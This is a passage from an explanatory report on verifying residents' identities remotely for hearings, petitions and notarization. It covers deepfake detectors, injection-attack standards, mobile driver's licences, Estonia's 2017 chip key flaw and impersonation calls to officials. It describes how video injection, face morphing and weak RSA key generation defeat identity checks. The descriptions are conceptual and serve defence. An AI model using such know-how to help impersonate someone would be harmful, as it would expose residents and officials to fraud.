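The detector had an AUC of 0.957 on fakes of different people from the same collection as its training videos. On three other collections it fell to 0.759, 0.853 and 0.802. At 0.759, it would rate a genuine video as more suspicious than a fake about one time in four. A rival detector that was trained on the same videos but did not use the trusted photo fell from 0.954 to 0.837, 0.927 and 0.802. The trusted photo did not solve the problem of unfamiliar fakes, and the simpler detector did better on two of the three new collections.

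The photo-based method was more reliable on poor images. Under the heaviest blurring, its AUC fell by 0.043, while the rival's fell by 0.29. This matters for a public service because its users have all kinds of phones. The results also depended on technical choices, such as how frames were selected. Picking them at random instead of in sequence raised the AUC from 0.853 to 0.942 on one dataset but lowered it slightly on another. Buyers should therefore be wary of a single accuracy figure, even if it is honestly reported.

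The method also can't catch an impostor who puts her own portrait on a forged licence, unless the provider compares her face with a photo from the issuer's records or another source it can verify.

### Device attestation

In device attestation, the phone uses a key protected by its hardware to sign a statement about its own condition, for instance that the operating system is unmodified and that the provider's genuine app is running. The provider's server checks the signature before accepting any video. If the app and the operating system are intact, replacing the camera's video is much harder.

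An attacker could still point an uncompromised phone at a screen showing a deepfake, but this would be a presentation attack rather than an injection. The screen might leave glare or moiré, which better liveness checks can detect. Attestation and liveness detection therefore complement each other, since attestation protects the path from the camera and liveness detection examines what is in front of it.

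The case for attestation rests more on this reasoning than on published trials. Zhang, Ye and colleagues, in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, recommend related measures, such as checking the app's environment more thoroughly and allowing face checks only from a few trusted devices. The second measure suits returning users better than new ones, because a city that has never dealt with Brandt has no reason yet to trust her phone.

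An office that requires attestation will have to offer another route to people whose devices can't provide it. An attacker may also choose that route, so it needs its own protection, such as a mailed code.

### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

CEN, a European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024 as a test method for attacks that replace the image after the camera captures it and before the software extracts the facial features. CEN published it because the standard for presentation attacks does not cover these attacks.

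The specification separates how the attacker gets false data into the system from the false data itself. A virtual camera is an example of the first and a face-swap video is an example of the second. This is useful because a product can be strong against one and weak against the other. Software that blocks virtual cameras might accept any deepfake that arrives by another route. The specification accordingly discusses two sets of defences:

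- Against the method of injection: detecting virtual sensors and securing the channel that carries the video.
- Against the fake: asking the user to respond to a challenge, making the challenge random, and looking for artefacts in the picture.

The laboratory can measure the injection detector alone or the complete system with the face match. It also tests genuine users, so a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. The specification rates attacks by the effort they need, which includes the attacker's time, skill, equipment, knowledge of the product, and access to the product and the victim's face. It treats finding an attack and carrying it out as separate phases, which matters for a petition or comment docket because one expert might spend a month finding a weakness that other people could then use thousands of times.

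Laboratories do not test masks or screens under this specification, so a buyer also needs the product's results for presentation attacks. Nor do they evaluate the product's cryptographic implementation, including the secure hardware that device attestation usually depends on. ISO/IEC is developing an international standard from the European one, with a first working draft dated April 2025.

The strongest published claim comes from a vendor, iProov, whose *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that its product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of genuine users. If that is right, a product can resist skilled attackers without turning away as many people as the Brno prototype did. But the result covers only one laboratory's attempts on one version of the product. A buyer should ask for the full report, which should show what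 kinds of injection the testers tried and on which devices.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In the clearest reported case, tax fraudsters used freely available deepfake software to get past a government-run face check and issue false invoices worth $76.2 million, according to Li and colleagues. The amount of tax lost may be different.

*Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, describes more recent cases. In early 2024, a fraud ring opened hundreds of accounts at a financial start-up in Southeast Asia, partly by submitting prerecorded deepfake clips. Between 2022 and 2024, attackers in Germany used deepfakes to pass video identity checks and obtained more than 3,000 fraudulent digital identities.

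These cases are plausible, but the sourcing is weak. For the German case, the report cites a page from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, but the page is from 2023 and can't document what happened in 2024. For a British regulator's response to a recent bank fraud, it cites a 2020 page from Jumio, another such company. Court judgments, police files or regulators' findings would be much better evidence.

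The same report includes an officially sourced case of a different attack. A committee set up by Nigeria's university admissions board reported more than 6,000 cases of examination fraud that used AI-assisted face morphing or blended fingerprints. A morph combines two people's faces into one picture so that both can match it. Morphing corrupts the registered photo rather than the live video, so even a perfect liveness check would pass both people.

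Industry figures on the number of attempts are even harder to interpret. Awudu and colleagues cite a 1,500% rise in Germany, from Sumsub, and a 527% rise in high-risk synthetic identities in Britain, from the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The British figure doesn't specifically measure video attacks, because a synthetic identity is an invented person, often with some real details, and a fraudster using one may never need to show a face.

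Vendors that report deepfake attacks count only the attempts they catch, and they also sell the detection tools. A rising count may mean that attacks have increased, or that the vendor has more customers or a better detector. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts every year. If a vendor catches 200 one year and 800 the next, it can truthfully report a 300% rise in detected deepfakes, even though the number of attacks has not changed and fewer are succeeding.

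Awudu and colleagues' own count has a similar problem. They list 10,500 "deepfake relevant" software flaws for 2024, but 7,443 of them are cross-site scripting, a common weakness that lets attackers run their own code on someone else's website. An attacker could use it to display a deepfake or any other content, so it isn't specific to deepfakes.

An office can get better figures from its own service by asking the provider to report accepted applicants who later turned out to be impostors, and how each one got in. Notices sent to residents' validated addresses are one way to find these impostors.

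### Which claims hold up, and for how long

A vendor's claim may be true for one kind of attack and say nothing about another. An office can use the evidence to judge the claims it is most likely to hear:

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Our liveness check has passed ISO/IEC 30107-3" | Resistance to the printouts, screens or masks that the laboratory tried; nothing about injected video |
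| "Users must move, so a deepfake can't pass" | Resistance to a fixed recording; very little against a live face swap, unless the product also looks for flaws in the picture |
| "We detect virtual cameras" | A useful warning sign, with many false alarms at strict settings and no protection against other routes |
| "We detect 95% of deepfakes" | Good performance on fakes like those in the test; probably worse on new ones |
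| "We have passed CEN/TS 18099" | Resistance to the injection attacks that the laboratory tried on that version; the best available evidence against injection |

How long a result remains useful depends on the attack. Printed photos have changed little, so an old result for them may still be a fair guide, but face swaps change much faster. Firc and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which used face-swap software from around 2022, found that covering the face was effective for detecting swaps. By 2026, one of the two tools they tried was harder to detect when the volunteer covered their face.

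Nobody seems to have measured how quickly resistance to injection declines, but the two-year interval between ETSI's required tests looks long for a service that relies mainly on the camera. A city could reasonably ask for a new injection test every year and after any major software change, using face-swap tools not included in the previous one. It should also write the test date, the software version and the rate of genuine users rejected into the contract, because a vendor can restore its score against new fakes by making the check stricter, which would reject more genuine residents like Brandt.

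## Using signed digital credentials instead of camera checks

Liveness checks and deepfake detectors test whether a picture is genuine, which gets harder as fakes improve. A provider that accepts a signed digital credential, such as a mobile driver's licence (mDL), instead checks a digital signature, which better image generators don't make easier to forge. The main weakness is enrolment, because if adding a licence to a phone takes only a selfie, an impostor could use a deepfake to add someone else's licence to their own phone.

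### Two keys and a list of hashes

An mDL relies on two private keys. The state's motor vehicle department holds one and signs licence data with it. Brandt's phone creates the other inside secure hardware, which should never release it. Each private key has a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.

Under ISO/IEC's standard for mDLs, the department adds a random number, called a salt, to each detail, or attribute, on the licence and computes a hash of the two together. A hash is a short string of fixed length that changes if the data changes. The department then signs a list containing the hashes, the phone's public key and an expiry date.

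When Brandt presents the licence, her phone sends the whole signed list, but only the attributes she has agreed to share, each with its salt. With invented values, it might look like this:

| Attribute | Salt | Hash in the signed list | Value and salt sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 27fa… | d113… | Yes |
| Family name | 9c41… | 5be0… | Yes |
| City of residence | e08b… | 7a92… | Yes |
| Street address | 613d… | c4f8… | No |
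| Date of birth | b75e… | 08d6… | No |

The provider hashes "Helen" with the salt 27fa… and checks that the result is d113…. If Brandt had altered her name, the hash would not match, and if she had altered the list, the check of the department's signature would fail.

The salts keep the other attributes secret. About 40,000 dates of birth are possible for people under 110, so without a salt, a computer could hash them all in an instant and find the match. The European Union's wallets use the same idea. The provider still receives the same list and public key each time, so it could link Brandt's visits unless the wallet rotates them or uses a zero-knowledge proof.

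A planning board that only needs to know whether a commenter lives in the city could ask for just the city of residence. A petition needs more information, because two signers from the same city would otherwise look identical. In both cases, the residence information comes from the address on the licence, which may be out of date.

### One presentation, step by step

Suppose Brandt uses her phone's browser to register for the March hearing.

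1. The city's identity provider generates a random challenge and sends it to her browser, with a list of the attributes it wants.
2. The browser adds the website's address and passes the request to her wallet, the app that holds the licence.
3. The wallet shows Brandt who is asking and for what. She agrees and unlocks the phone's key with her fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone signs a record of the session that covers the challenge and the website's address. It encrypts this signature, the signed list and the chosen attributes, and sends them to the provider.
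5. The provider checks the department's signature, recomputes the hashes and confirms that the licence has not expired.
6. The provider takes the phone's public key from the signed list and uses it to check the signature on the session.

The department's signature shows that the details are genuine, and the phone's signature shows that the phone the department enrolled is taking part now. Somebody who copied an earlier presentation could not reuse it, because the provider sends a new challenge each time.

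Signing the website's address protects Brandt from a fake registration page. A fraudster running one could pass the real provider's challenge to her, but her phone would sign the fake page's address and the provider would reject the result. The protection is weaker if she starts on a laptop and scans a QR code with her phone, since the phone may be unable to verify which site displayed the code.

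### Attacks that a signature stops

According to FedScoop's *Login.gov looks to accept mobile driver’s licenses in ‘near future’*, an official at Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, described overseas fraud rings that put their own portraits on convincing fake licences and then take a genuine selfie. Because the selfie matches the portrait, only the document check can catch them, and that check was the weakest part of the Homeland Security tests. They can't produce the motor vehicle department's digital signature, so they can't make a working mobile driver's licence (mDL). The official and other panelists said mDLs would not be foolproof.

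| Threat | Does a signed credential stop it? |
|---|---|
| Forged or AI-generated licence | Yes, unless the forger obtains the department's signing key |
| Synthetic face or injected video during the city's check | Yes, because the provider does not use a camera |
| Copy of an earlier presentation | Yes, because the challenge has changed |
| Stolen phone | Only if the thief cannot unlock the key |
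| Lent phone | No, if the holder unlocks it |
| Holder acting under pressure or deception | No |
| Fraud when the department issues the credential | No |
| Weak account recovery | No |

A wallet can tie the licence to one enrolled face or fingerprint, but that doesn't stop Brandt from lending her son the unlocked phone. To catch that at a video hearing, the clerk can request the signed portrait and compare it with the speaker, but deepfakes then become a problem again because she is relying on what the camera shows.

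Account recovery can bypass the credential. After Brandt has proved her identity with her mDL, the provider may let her log in with a password and a code. An attacker who takes over her email and resets the password never has to present a licence. The provider can prevent this by requiring the mDL for every account reset, with a slower route for people who have lost their phones.

### Enrolment is the weak point

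Before the department issues Helen Brandt's digital licence, it has to decide that the phone requesting it is hers. *Digital IDs and driver’s licenses take steps forward in Virginia, Georgia* (Biometric Update) reports that residents set up Virginia's app by scanning an identity document and passing a face check. *Apple Launches Digital ID, Letting You Carry Your Passport in Apple Wallet* (WeRSM) reports that users create Apple's digital ID from a US passport by scanning its photo page and chip, taking a selfie and making a few head movements.

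These are also camera checks, although a motor vehicle department can do them better than a city's provider can because it has Brandt's portrait on file to compare with the selfie. Someone with her licence details and a good face swap might still pass. The impostor would then have a real mDL in Brandt's name, with a genuine signature and a key on his own phone, and later signature checks would not reveal the fraud.

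Suppose 1,000 attackers try to enrol phones under other people's names, and the department's selfie check stops 95% of them. The other 50 get credentials. A city running an equally good selfie check itself would also let in about 50 impostors. But the 50 with credentials can use them at every service that accepts mDLs until the licences expire or the department revokes them.

NIST counts an mDL as superior evidence, a grade that requires the issuer to have enrolled the holder in an attended session. Brandt visited a counter to get her plastic licence. That visit is good evidence that the department's records are right, but it doesn't show who owns the phone later used to request a digital copy. The standard licence data has no field for how the department checked the phone's owner, so a provider has to ask each state.

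The risk at enrolment also recurs, because the phone's key can't be copied to a new phone and the department has to enrol people again when they upgrade. If holders replace their phones every three years, 8 million of them would generate about 2.7 million enrolments a year, and an impostor could plausibly claim to be a holder with a new phone.

One advantage of moving the risk to the department is that a single organisation can devote enough resources to guarding against it. The department could require a visit to a counter or kiosk to enrol the first phone, mail a code to the address on file, limit each licence to one phone at a time, and write to the holder whenever a new phone is enrolled. It could also require device attestation. For a remote ballot, an office should probably accept only mDLs from states that require more than a selfie check for enrolment.

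Countries with chips in their identity cards have a better option than camera checks, because a phone can read the card's chip and ask for its PIN. But a digital identity wallet is only as secure as the least secure way to activate it. Italians can activate theirs with a chip card or with SPID, an existing national login whose private providers enrol some customers by video.

### Mobile licences in the United States

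Login.gov began widely accepting mobile driver's licenses in September 2026. *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026) reports that it supports only those in Google Wallet and Samsung Wallet, which leaves out Apple Wallet, and is working on adding others. Login.gov's newsletter *New ID type* (2026) says users no longer have to photograph a document or type in their address, and can preview what they will share.

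Twenty states and one territory offered mobile driver's licenses (mDLs) as of March 2026, covering about 71.5 million people. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, says 8 million people use them, while Login.gov's help page *About Mobile Driver's Licenses* gives an estimate of 4.5 million holders. Both sources give the same number of states and the same coverage, so the two counts of holders were probably made differently or at different times. Depending on the count, about 11% or 6% of the people who could have an mDL have one.

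Mobile IDs are becoming available faster than they are being used. According to McConvey's *Georgia mDL, trucker app hit adoption milestones* (2026), Georgia reports 800,000 mobile IDs. In July, California opened its program to 60% of licensed drivers, but LAist's *More than half of California drivers can now use a mobile ID* (2026) reports that the IDs are mainly useful at airport security. NIST (2026) also says there are few ways to use mobile driver's licenses and is running a project to add more.

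A city that accepted only mDLs today would exclude most of its residents. If it also accepts photographed licences, an impostor will choose that route, and Brandt's own mDL would not stop someone from uploading a forged licence in her name. Accepting mDLs therefore makes the service easier to use right away, but much safer only if the other routes are also strong. A provider could reduce the risk by letting Brandt lock her record, so that any new account in her name requires her mDL or a visit in person.

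At the end of July 2026, Login.gov judged itself to be in line with NIST's 2025 guidelines, but an independent assessor had not finished checking. It offers its partners test results for its AI tools on request.

### Europe's wallets at the deadline

EU law gives every member state until 24 December 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds an identity credential and other official documents. Most will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted only three member states that had delivered a wallet by mid-September. On 26 October, the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, run by the wallet company iGrant.io, listed three wallets in production across 37 European jurisdictions. Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, said practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's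 *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

| Country | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | AltID app released, without the full functions of an EU wallet |
| Italy | IT-Wallet available through the government's IO app |
| Romania | ROWallet launched by early September |
| Poland | Existing mObywatel app has nearly 10 million users; government promises EU wallet functions by the end of the year |
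| Germany | d-you wallet due on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners |
| Latvia | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

The tracker marks Denmark and Italy as live. Romania may be the third, since *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports its launch. The German date comes from a government announcement covered in *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (Liang, 2026).

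A wallet can be available without being certified as secure. In a draft certification scheme, the EU's cybersecurity agency said that no wallet was certified in early 2026 and that it expected no security standard by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). Ozols said in December that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Offices in Europe should treat the wallets as an extra option for 2027 and ask how each country enrols its users.

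### Estonia's card and its 2017 flaw

National chip cards are the best evidence that signed credentials work at scale. Estonia introduced its card in 2002, and nearly every resident has one. The chip holds two private keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents, each with its own PIN. Estonians use them for taxes, banking, contracts and voting. Unlike an mDL, the card does not offer selective disclosure, so logging in reveals the holder's name and personal code.

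Estonia is small, made its identity card compulsory, and built services around it early. Germany added an online function to its identity cards in 2010, but few people used it over the next decade, partly because few services accepted it. The technology worked in both countries, so an American city shouldn't expect Estonian levels of use just because its state issues mobile driver's licenses (mDLs).

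The Estonian system had a serious failure in 2017. Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno found that a widely used chip made by Infineon generated weak keys. The keys used RSA, a method that relies on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone may know their product, which is part of the public key, but finding the primes from the product should be impossible in practice. To save time, the chip built each prime *p* by a formula:

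*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed number, the product of the first 126 primes for keys of the size Estonia used. Only *k* and *a* varied, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. An attacker could recognise a weak key from the public key alone, then calculate the private key without access to the card. The researchers estimated that this calculation would take up to about 140 years on one processor core, or cost $20,000 to $40,000 on rented computers.

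About 760,000 Estonian cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people. Breaking them all at $20,000 each would have cost about $15 billion, so a mass attack was unlikely, but an attacker could have afforded to break the card of a minister or a wealthy businessman. The researchers notified Estonia at the end of August. The government told the public on 5 September and suspended the affected certificates in early November. Holders could replace their keys online, because the same chip could generate a different type of key without the faulty formula.

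Nobody has found a case of anyone exploiting the flaw, but this is weak reassurance because a signature made with a calculated key looks exactly like the holder's own. In 2020, Arnis Parsovs of the University of Tartu showed that the manufacturer had also generated some keys outside the chip, and that a few cardholders had the same key as someone else.

A hardware flaw can undermine every credential of the same type at once, whereas a deepfake has to defeat one check at a time. Estonia recovered because it could replace keys remotely and many people had Mobile-ID, an alternative on the phone's SIM card. A city that relies on mDLs needs a similar fallback in case a popular phone's secure hardware turns out to be faulty.

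### Dependence on phone makers and the state

Critics object that these credentials give a few phone companies control over who can prove their identity and to whom. Ping Identity, which sells login software, explains that Apple and Google both require organisations to get approval before requesting credentials from the companies' wallets. A city could therefore need a company's permission to ask its own residents for a licence that their state issued.

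Ping Identity responds that approval protects users from data harvesting and fraudulent websites, which is a real benefit. People also don't have to use Apple's or Google's wallet. Some states have their own apps, and Manaila and Tullis point out that EU countries may build wallets themselves, commission them or recognise independent ones. But nearly all of these apps still run on Apple's or Google's operating system and depend on the phone's hardware to protect the key. A chip card with a cheap reader avoids that dependence, which is a good reason for countries that have such cards to keep them. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), says that the wallet will be voluntary and that people can continue using their cards and Mobile-ID.

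The other worry is that one state-backed identity will become necessary for everything. Login.gov has more than 180 million accounts, and its *Program Roadmap (Interim)* (2026) calls it "one account for government". Kimery (2026) reports in *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* that federal agencies have a year to add it to covered websites for their most heavily used services. Using one account means private vendors hold fewer copies of people's documents, but a mistaken lockout or a stolen account could affect a person's benefits, taxes and right to be heard at the same time.

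Defenders can reply that states, not the federal government, issue mDLs, and that Login.gov doesn't require them. Those are good answers as long as the alternatives remain usable, and an office can help by accepting more than one provider and keeping an option that needs no phone. The more likely problem for civic participation is that signed credentials make identity checks quick and easy. An agency that would never ask commenters to scan a passport might ask them to tap a button in a digital wallet, even though commenting requires no identity check.

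## Identifying people on live video: public hearings and remote notarization

A signed credential can show that Helen Brandt's phone registered for a hearing, but the clerk still has to decide whether the woman on the video call is Brandt. Notaries who witness signatures by webcam have the same problem, and in Texas they can lose their commissions for failing to identify a signer properly. In controlled tests, people recognize deepfakes only slightly more often than they would by guessing, so clerks and notaries need safeguards beyond watching the video. One of the most common, a quiz about the signer's past, is less secure than it seems.

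### How well people recognize deepfakes

The broadest evidence comes from Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), who combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 57.3% for video and 55.5% across all media, when guessing would score 50%. Both margins of error include 50%. Average accuracy for audio was 62.1%, but that figure comes from only eight results, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 83%.

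Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of still faces in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* and found an overall accuracy of 56.1%. They conclude that people beat chance, while Diel and colleagues conclude that they don't, but the two overall averages are less than a point apart. A clerk who is right 56% of the time would be a weak safeguard. Participants judged real faces more accurately than fake ones, which suggests that people tend to assume a face is real.

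People may do better with talking video, which offers more clues. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of genuine ones. They were equally confident about both, so a clerk's confidence is very weak evidence that a video is genuine.

Suppose 1,000 people speak by video at council hearings over a few years, and one of them is an impostor. A clerk with the same accuracy would have a 72% chance of suspecting the impostor, but she would also suspect about 210 genuine speakers (21% of 999). Her suspicion would be a reasonable basis for asking another question, but not for cutting anyone off.

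Training helps a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged videos twice, with corrective feedback. On one collection of videos, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, mainly because participants missed fewer fakes. They still overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, found mixed results from attempts to improve detection.

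Voice impersonation matters too, because some hearings take comments by telephone. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to genuine and synthetic speech. They caught 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Voice cloning has improved since. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants recognized a synthetic voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time.

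These experiments differ from a hearing in ways that could make impostors either easier or harder to detect. The participants knew that some of the material was fake, which a clerk normally wouldn't know, but they judged recordings and couldn't ask questions as a clerk can. The speakers were also often strangers to them. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone might be less convincing to somebody who knows the speaker's voice well, such as a friend or partner. That seems plausible, but impostors have recently come close to fooling officials who did know the person.

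### The call to Senator Cardin

In September 2024, Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email from someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. They spoke over Zoom. Cardin and his staff had met Kuleba before, and according to a Senate security notice quoted in NBC News' *Sen. Ben Cardin says he was targeted by apparent deepfake call* (2024), the caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had at those meetings.

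The caller aroused suspicion by asking politically charged questions about the coming US election and demanding to know whether Cardin supported long-range missile strikes into Russia. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. Punchbowl News, which broke the story, reported that the FBI was investigating. Kuleba said publicly that he was "99 percent sure" Russian pranksters were responsible, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The reports describe the video as a probable deepfake but don't say what software the caller used.

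Cardin's staff noticed the impostor because he overplayed his part and they knew how Kuleba normally talked. A more patient caller might have got the answers he wanted. The clerk at Brandt's hearing is in a weaker position, since she has probably never met Brandt and can't tell whether an odd remark is out of character.

Knowing someone is not always enough to detect an impersonation, either. In May 2026, a caller claiming to be Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, telephoned Deividas Matulionis, an adviser to Lithuania's president who knows Umerov. Matulionis told reporters that he was "almost convinced" by the voice, which he believes was an AI imitation, according to Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026). The pranksters Vovan and Lexus said they had made the call, although Matulionis suspects Russian intelligence. OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake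 Attack Targets Greek National Security Advisor* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident database, describes the same pair deceiving a Greek official with cloned voices and deepfakes. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence about the tools the callers used.

Vovan and Lexus were impersonating people on calls before good deepfakes were widely available. Res Publica, a Lithuanian site, describes a 2020 call in which they posed as the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tikhanovskaya and got officials of an American foundation to talk about their part in the protests in Belarus. In 2021, an impostor met lawmakers from several parliaments by video as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. One of the lawmakers, Žygimantas Pavilionis, told LRT (2021), Lithuania's public broadcaster, that he suspected a deepfake. Vovan and Lexus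 later said they had used make-up. The weakness in all these cases was that somebody agreed to a call before checking who had asked for it.

### Prompts and call-backs

A clerk or notary who has doubts can ask the person on screen to do something unexpected. *Digitally Disguised*, a 2024 paper from the National Notary Association, the main US trade group for notaries, suggests asking a signer to wave, clap or shrug. It also advises notaries to check that the signer blinks and changes expression naturally, and to look for mismatched lip movements and skin that looks too young or old for the person.

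Some of this advice is out of date. Asking someone to wave still exposes a prerecorded fake, but a live face swap copies the impostor's own blinks and smiles, so these are no longer good evidence that the face is genuine. In the Brno experiment by Firc and colleagues, prompts made face swaps easier to detect, but the detection was done by software, not people. Five gestures worked about as well as the whole session, with an AUC of 0.987. A single smile had an AUC of only 0.643 against one face-swap tool, although the researchers had too few recordings to draw conclusions about individual gestures.

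A clerk shouldn't rely on spotting delays either. The face swaps in that experiment added only about a second to each gesture, and an honest speaker with a slow connection may lag by more.

Separate confirmation doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. The clerk contacts the person through a channel she had before the request arrived and asks whether they are the one on the call or have registered to speak. Even with a perfect copy of Brandt's face, an impersonator would also need access to Brandt's phone.

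The contact details used to check a request must come from a source other than the request itself. Matulionis's staff thought the caller's number was right, but later found that only the last four digits were genuine. His side then contacted its Ukrainian counterparts, according to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026). Cardin's office also contacted the State Department only after talking to the impostor, and lawmakers checked with the real Volkov only after several of them had met an impostor. Each of them could have checked beforehand with a phone call.

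A city is unlikely to have a trusted phone number for every resident. It could use one from an earlier dealing, such as a permit application, or mail a code to the address on the voter roll. The National Notary Association suggests that the notary and signer agree on a keyword in advance, which helps only if they do so over a channel the impostor doesn't control. Call-backs also fail against a SIM swap or a son who answers his mother's phone. But they don't get weaker as face-swapping software improves, unlike a clerk's ability to spot fakes.

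### What hearings may ask of speakers

The law may limit what officials can ask of people at a hearing. California's Brown Act requires local bodies to let everyone attend their meetings. According to a bill text from the California Legislature (2021), a body may not require people to register a name or give other information as a condition of attending. Because this rule concerns attendance, a city might argue that it could still ask speakers for their names, but a cautious clerk would treat the name as optional.

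California also passed a law in 2025, SB 707, that requires county boards of supervisors to take comments by telephone or two-way video if the county has more than 30,000 people, according to the California State Association of Counties' *SB 707 (Durazo)* (2025). The boards may limit speaking time if the limits match those for people in the room. Larger cities must also offer remote participation, starting in July 2026. Government Technology's *New Law Prompts California Cities to Restore Online Comments* reports that Santa Rosa, which had been taking comments only in writing or in person, would bring back online comment.

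A county can meet this duty with a telephone line, so the clerk may not be able to see some speakers. If Brandt's city were in California, it probably couldn't require even an IAL1 check for ordinary public comment. The clerk could still record that a speaker "gave her name as Helen Brandt", tell the council that nobody has verified the names, and correct the minutes if the real Brandt objects. She could limit identity checks to witnesses the council invites or puts under oath.

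Courts need more certainty about identity and have more ways to get it. Rule 43(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows testimony by live transmission "for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards". The committee that drafted the rule wrote in its notes that the safeguards must ensure accurate identification of the witness and protect against influence from people in the room with them, but it left the method to the judge.

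The rule works partly because trials are adversarial. The lawyer who calls a witness has usually met her, and the other side may have questioned her in a deposition, so several people would notice a stranger and have a motive to say so. A rezoning hearing isn't set up this way, and Brandt's neighbours may not be watching when somebody impersonates her.

A court can also ask a notary to identify the witness. Texas lets online notaries, who are licensed to work by video, give oaths remotely. The Texas Secretary of State's *Online Notary Public Educational Information* includes sample forms for sworn statements and depositions. The court then has a named official who checked the witness's identity, and a recording to consult if anyone disputes it. A council could do the same for its sworn witnesses, but it would have to accept the weaknesses of remote notarization.

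Most published cases of video impersonation involve ministers, advisers and lawmakers, and nearly all took place on private calls. The false Volkov's meetings with members of parliamentary committees come closest to a hearing. There seems to be no case of somebody using a deepfake to testify as an ordinary resident at a council meeting. Impersonating Brandt may not be worth the trouble when an impostor could simply make up a name. Such cases may also have gone unnoticed, since few councils check speakers' identities.

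### A remote notarization from start to finish

A notary confirms who signed a document and that they did so willingly. In remote online notarization (RON), the signer appears by live video instead of in the notary's office. By 2024, 47 US states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing some form of RON, according to the National Notary Association.

Suppose Brandt wants to give her son power of attorney to sell her house, and uses a notary licensed in Texas. Under Texas rules, she can be anywhere, but the notary must be in Texas.

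1. Brandt logs in to a platform, a website that connects signers with notaries and hosts the video call. She photographs the front and back of her driver's licence.
2. A third party carries out credential analysis. It checks the licence's security features and compares the details with records from the state or another authoritative source. It then sends the result to the notary.
3. A third party gives Brandt a knowledge-based authentication (KBA) quiz about her past.
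4. The notary joins the video call and compares Brandt's face with the licence that went through credential analysis.
5. The notary talks to her to judge whether she understands the document and is signing freely. She then signs it electronically.
6. The notary adds a certificate, which must state that the notarization took place online. The notary's electronic seal and digital certificate make any later change to the document detectable.
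7. The platform's recording of the call goes into the notary's records along with a journal entry. The entry covers the time, the kind of act, the document, Brandt's name and address, how the notary identified her, and any fee.

The Texas Secretary of State's *Identity Proofing and Credential Analysis* says that a third party, not the notary, has to provide the second and third steps. The state doesn't keep a list of approved companies, so each notary has to find one that can show it meets the requirements. A notary who fails to identify a signer properly, or to take reasonable steps to protect the call from interception, can face discipline under the Secretary of State's *Chapter 87. Notary Public*.

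The recording is the main advantage over paper notarization, which usually leaves only a signature, a stamp and perhaps a line in a journal. If Brandt later denies having signed, a court can watch what happened. Texas requires notaries to keep the recording for five years and New York for ten, which somewhat reduces the signer's privacy.

Most states also let a notary skip the licence and the quiz for someone the notary knows personally. The National Notary Association considers this one of the methods most vulnerable to deepfakes, since the impostor only has to look and sound like that person to the notary. It has the same concern about letting a witness vouch for the signer, as most states do. An impostor could pose as a witness the notary knows. California's law on remote notarization, which takes full effect by 2030, allows neither method. Matulionis's experience gives other states good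 reason to do the same.

### How the quiz works

Notaries use dynamic knowledge-based authentication (KBA), which draws its questions from records about the signer instead of answers she chose in advance. A company looks up the signer in credit and public records and writes multiple-choice questions from what it finds. One of the National Notary Association's examples asks for last month's mortgage balance, and another asks which of five addresses has no connection to the signer.

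The Texas Administrative Code's *Identity Proofing and Credential Analysis Standards* requires at least five questions with at least five possible answers each, and a score of at least 80%, so Brandt has to get four right on a five-question quiz. Most states also set a two-minute time limit to stop people from looking up the answers. If Brandt fails in Texas, she can try once more within 24 hours. If she fails again, she has to wait at least 24 hours before another attempt with the same notary.

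The chance that an impostor passes depends on how many answers he knows. Somebody who guesses every answer has a 0.2 chance on each question. The chance of getting exactly four right is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64%, and the chance of getting all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Together, they make about 0.7%. The odds improve quickly if he knows some answers and guesses the rest:

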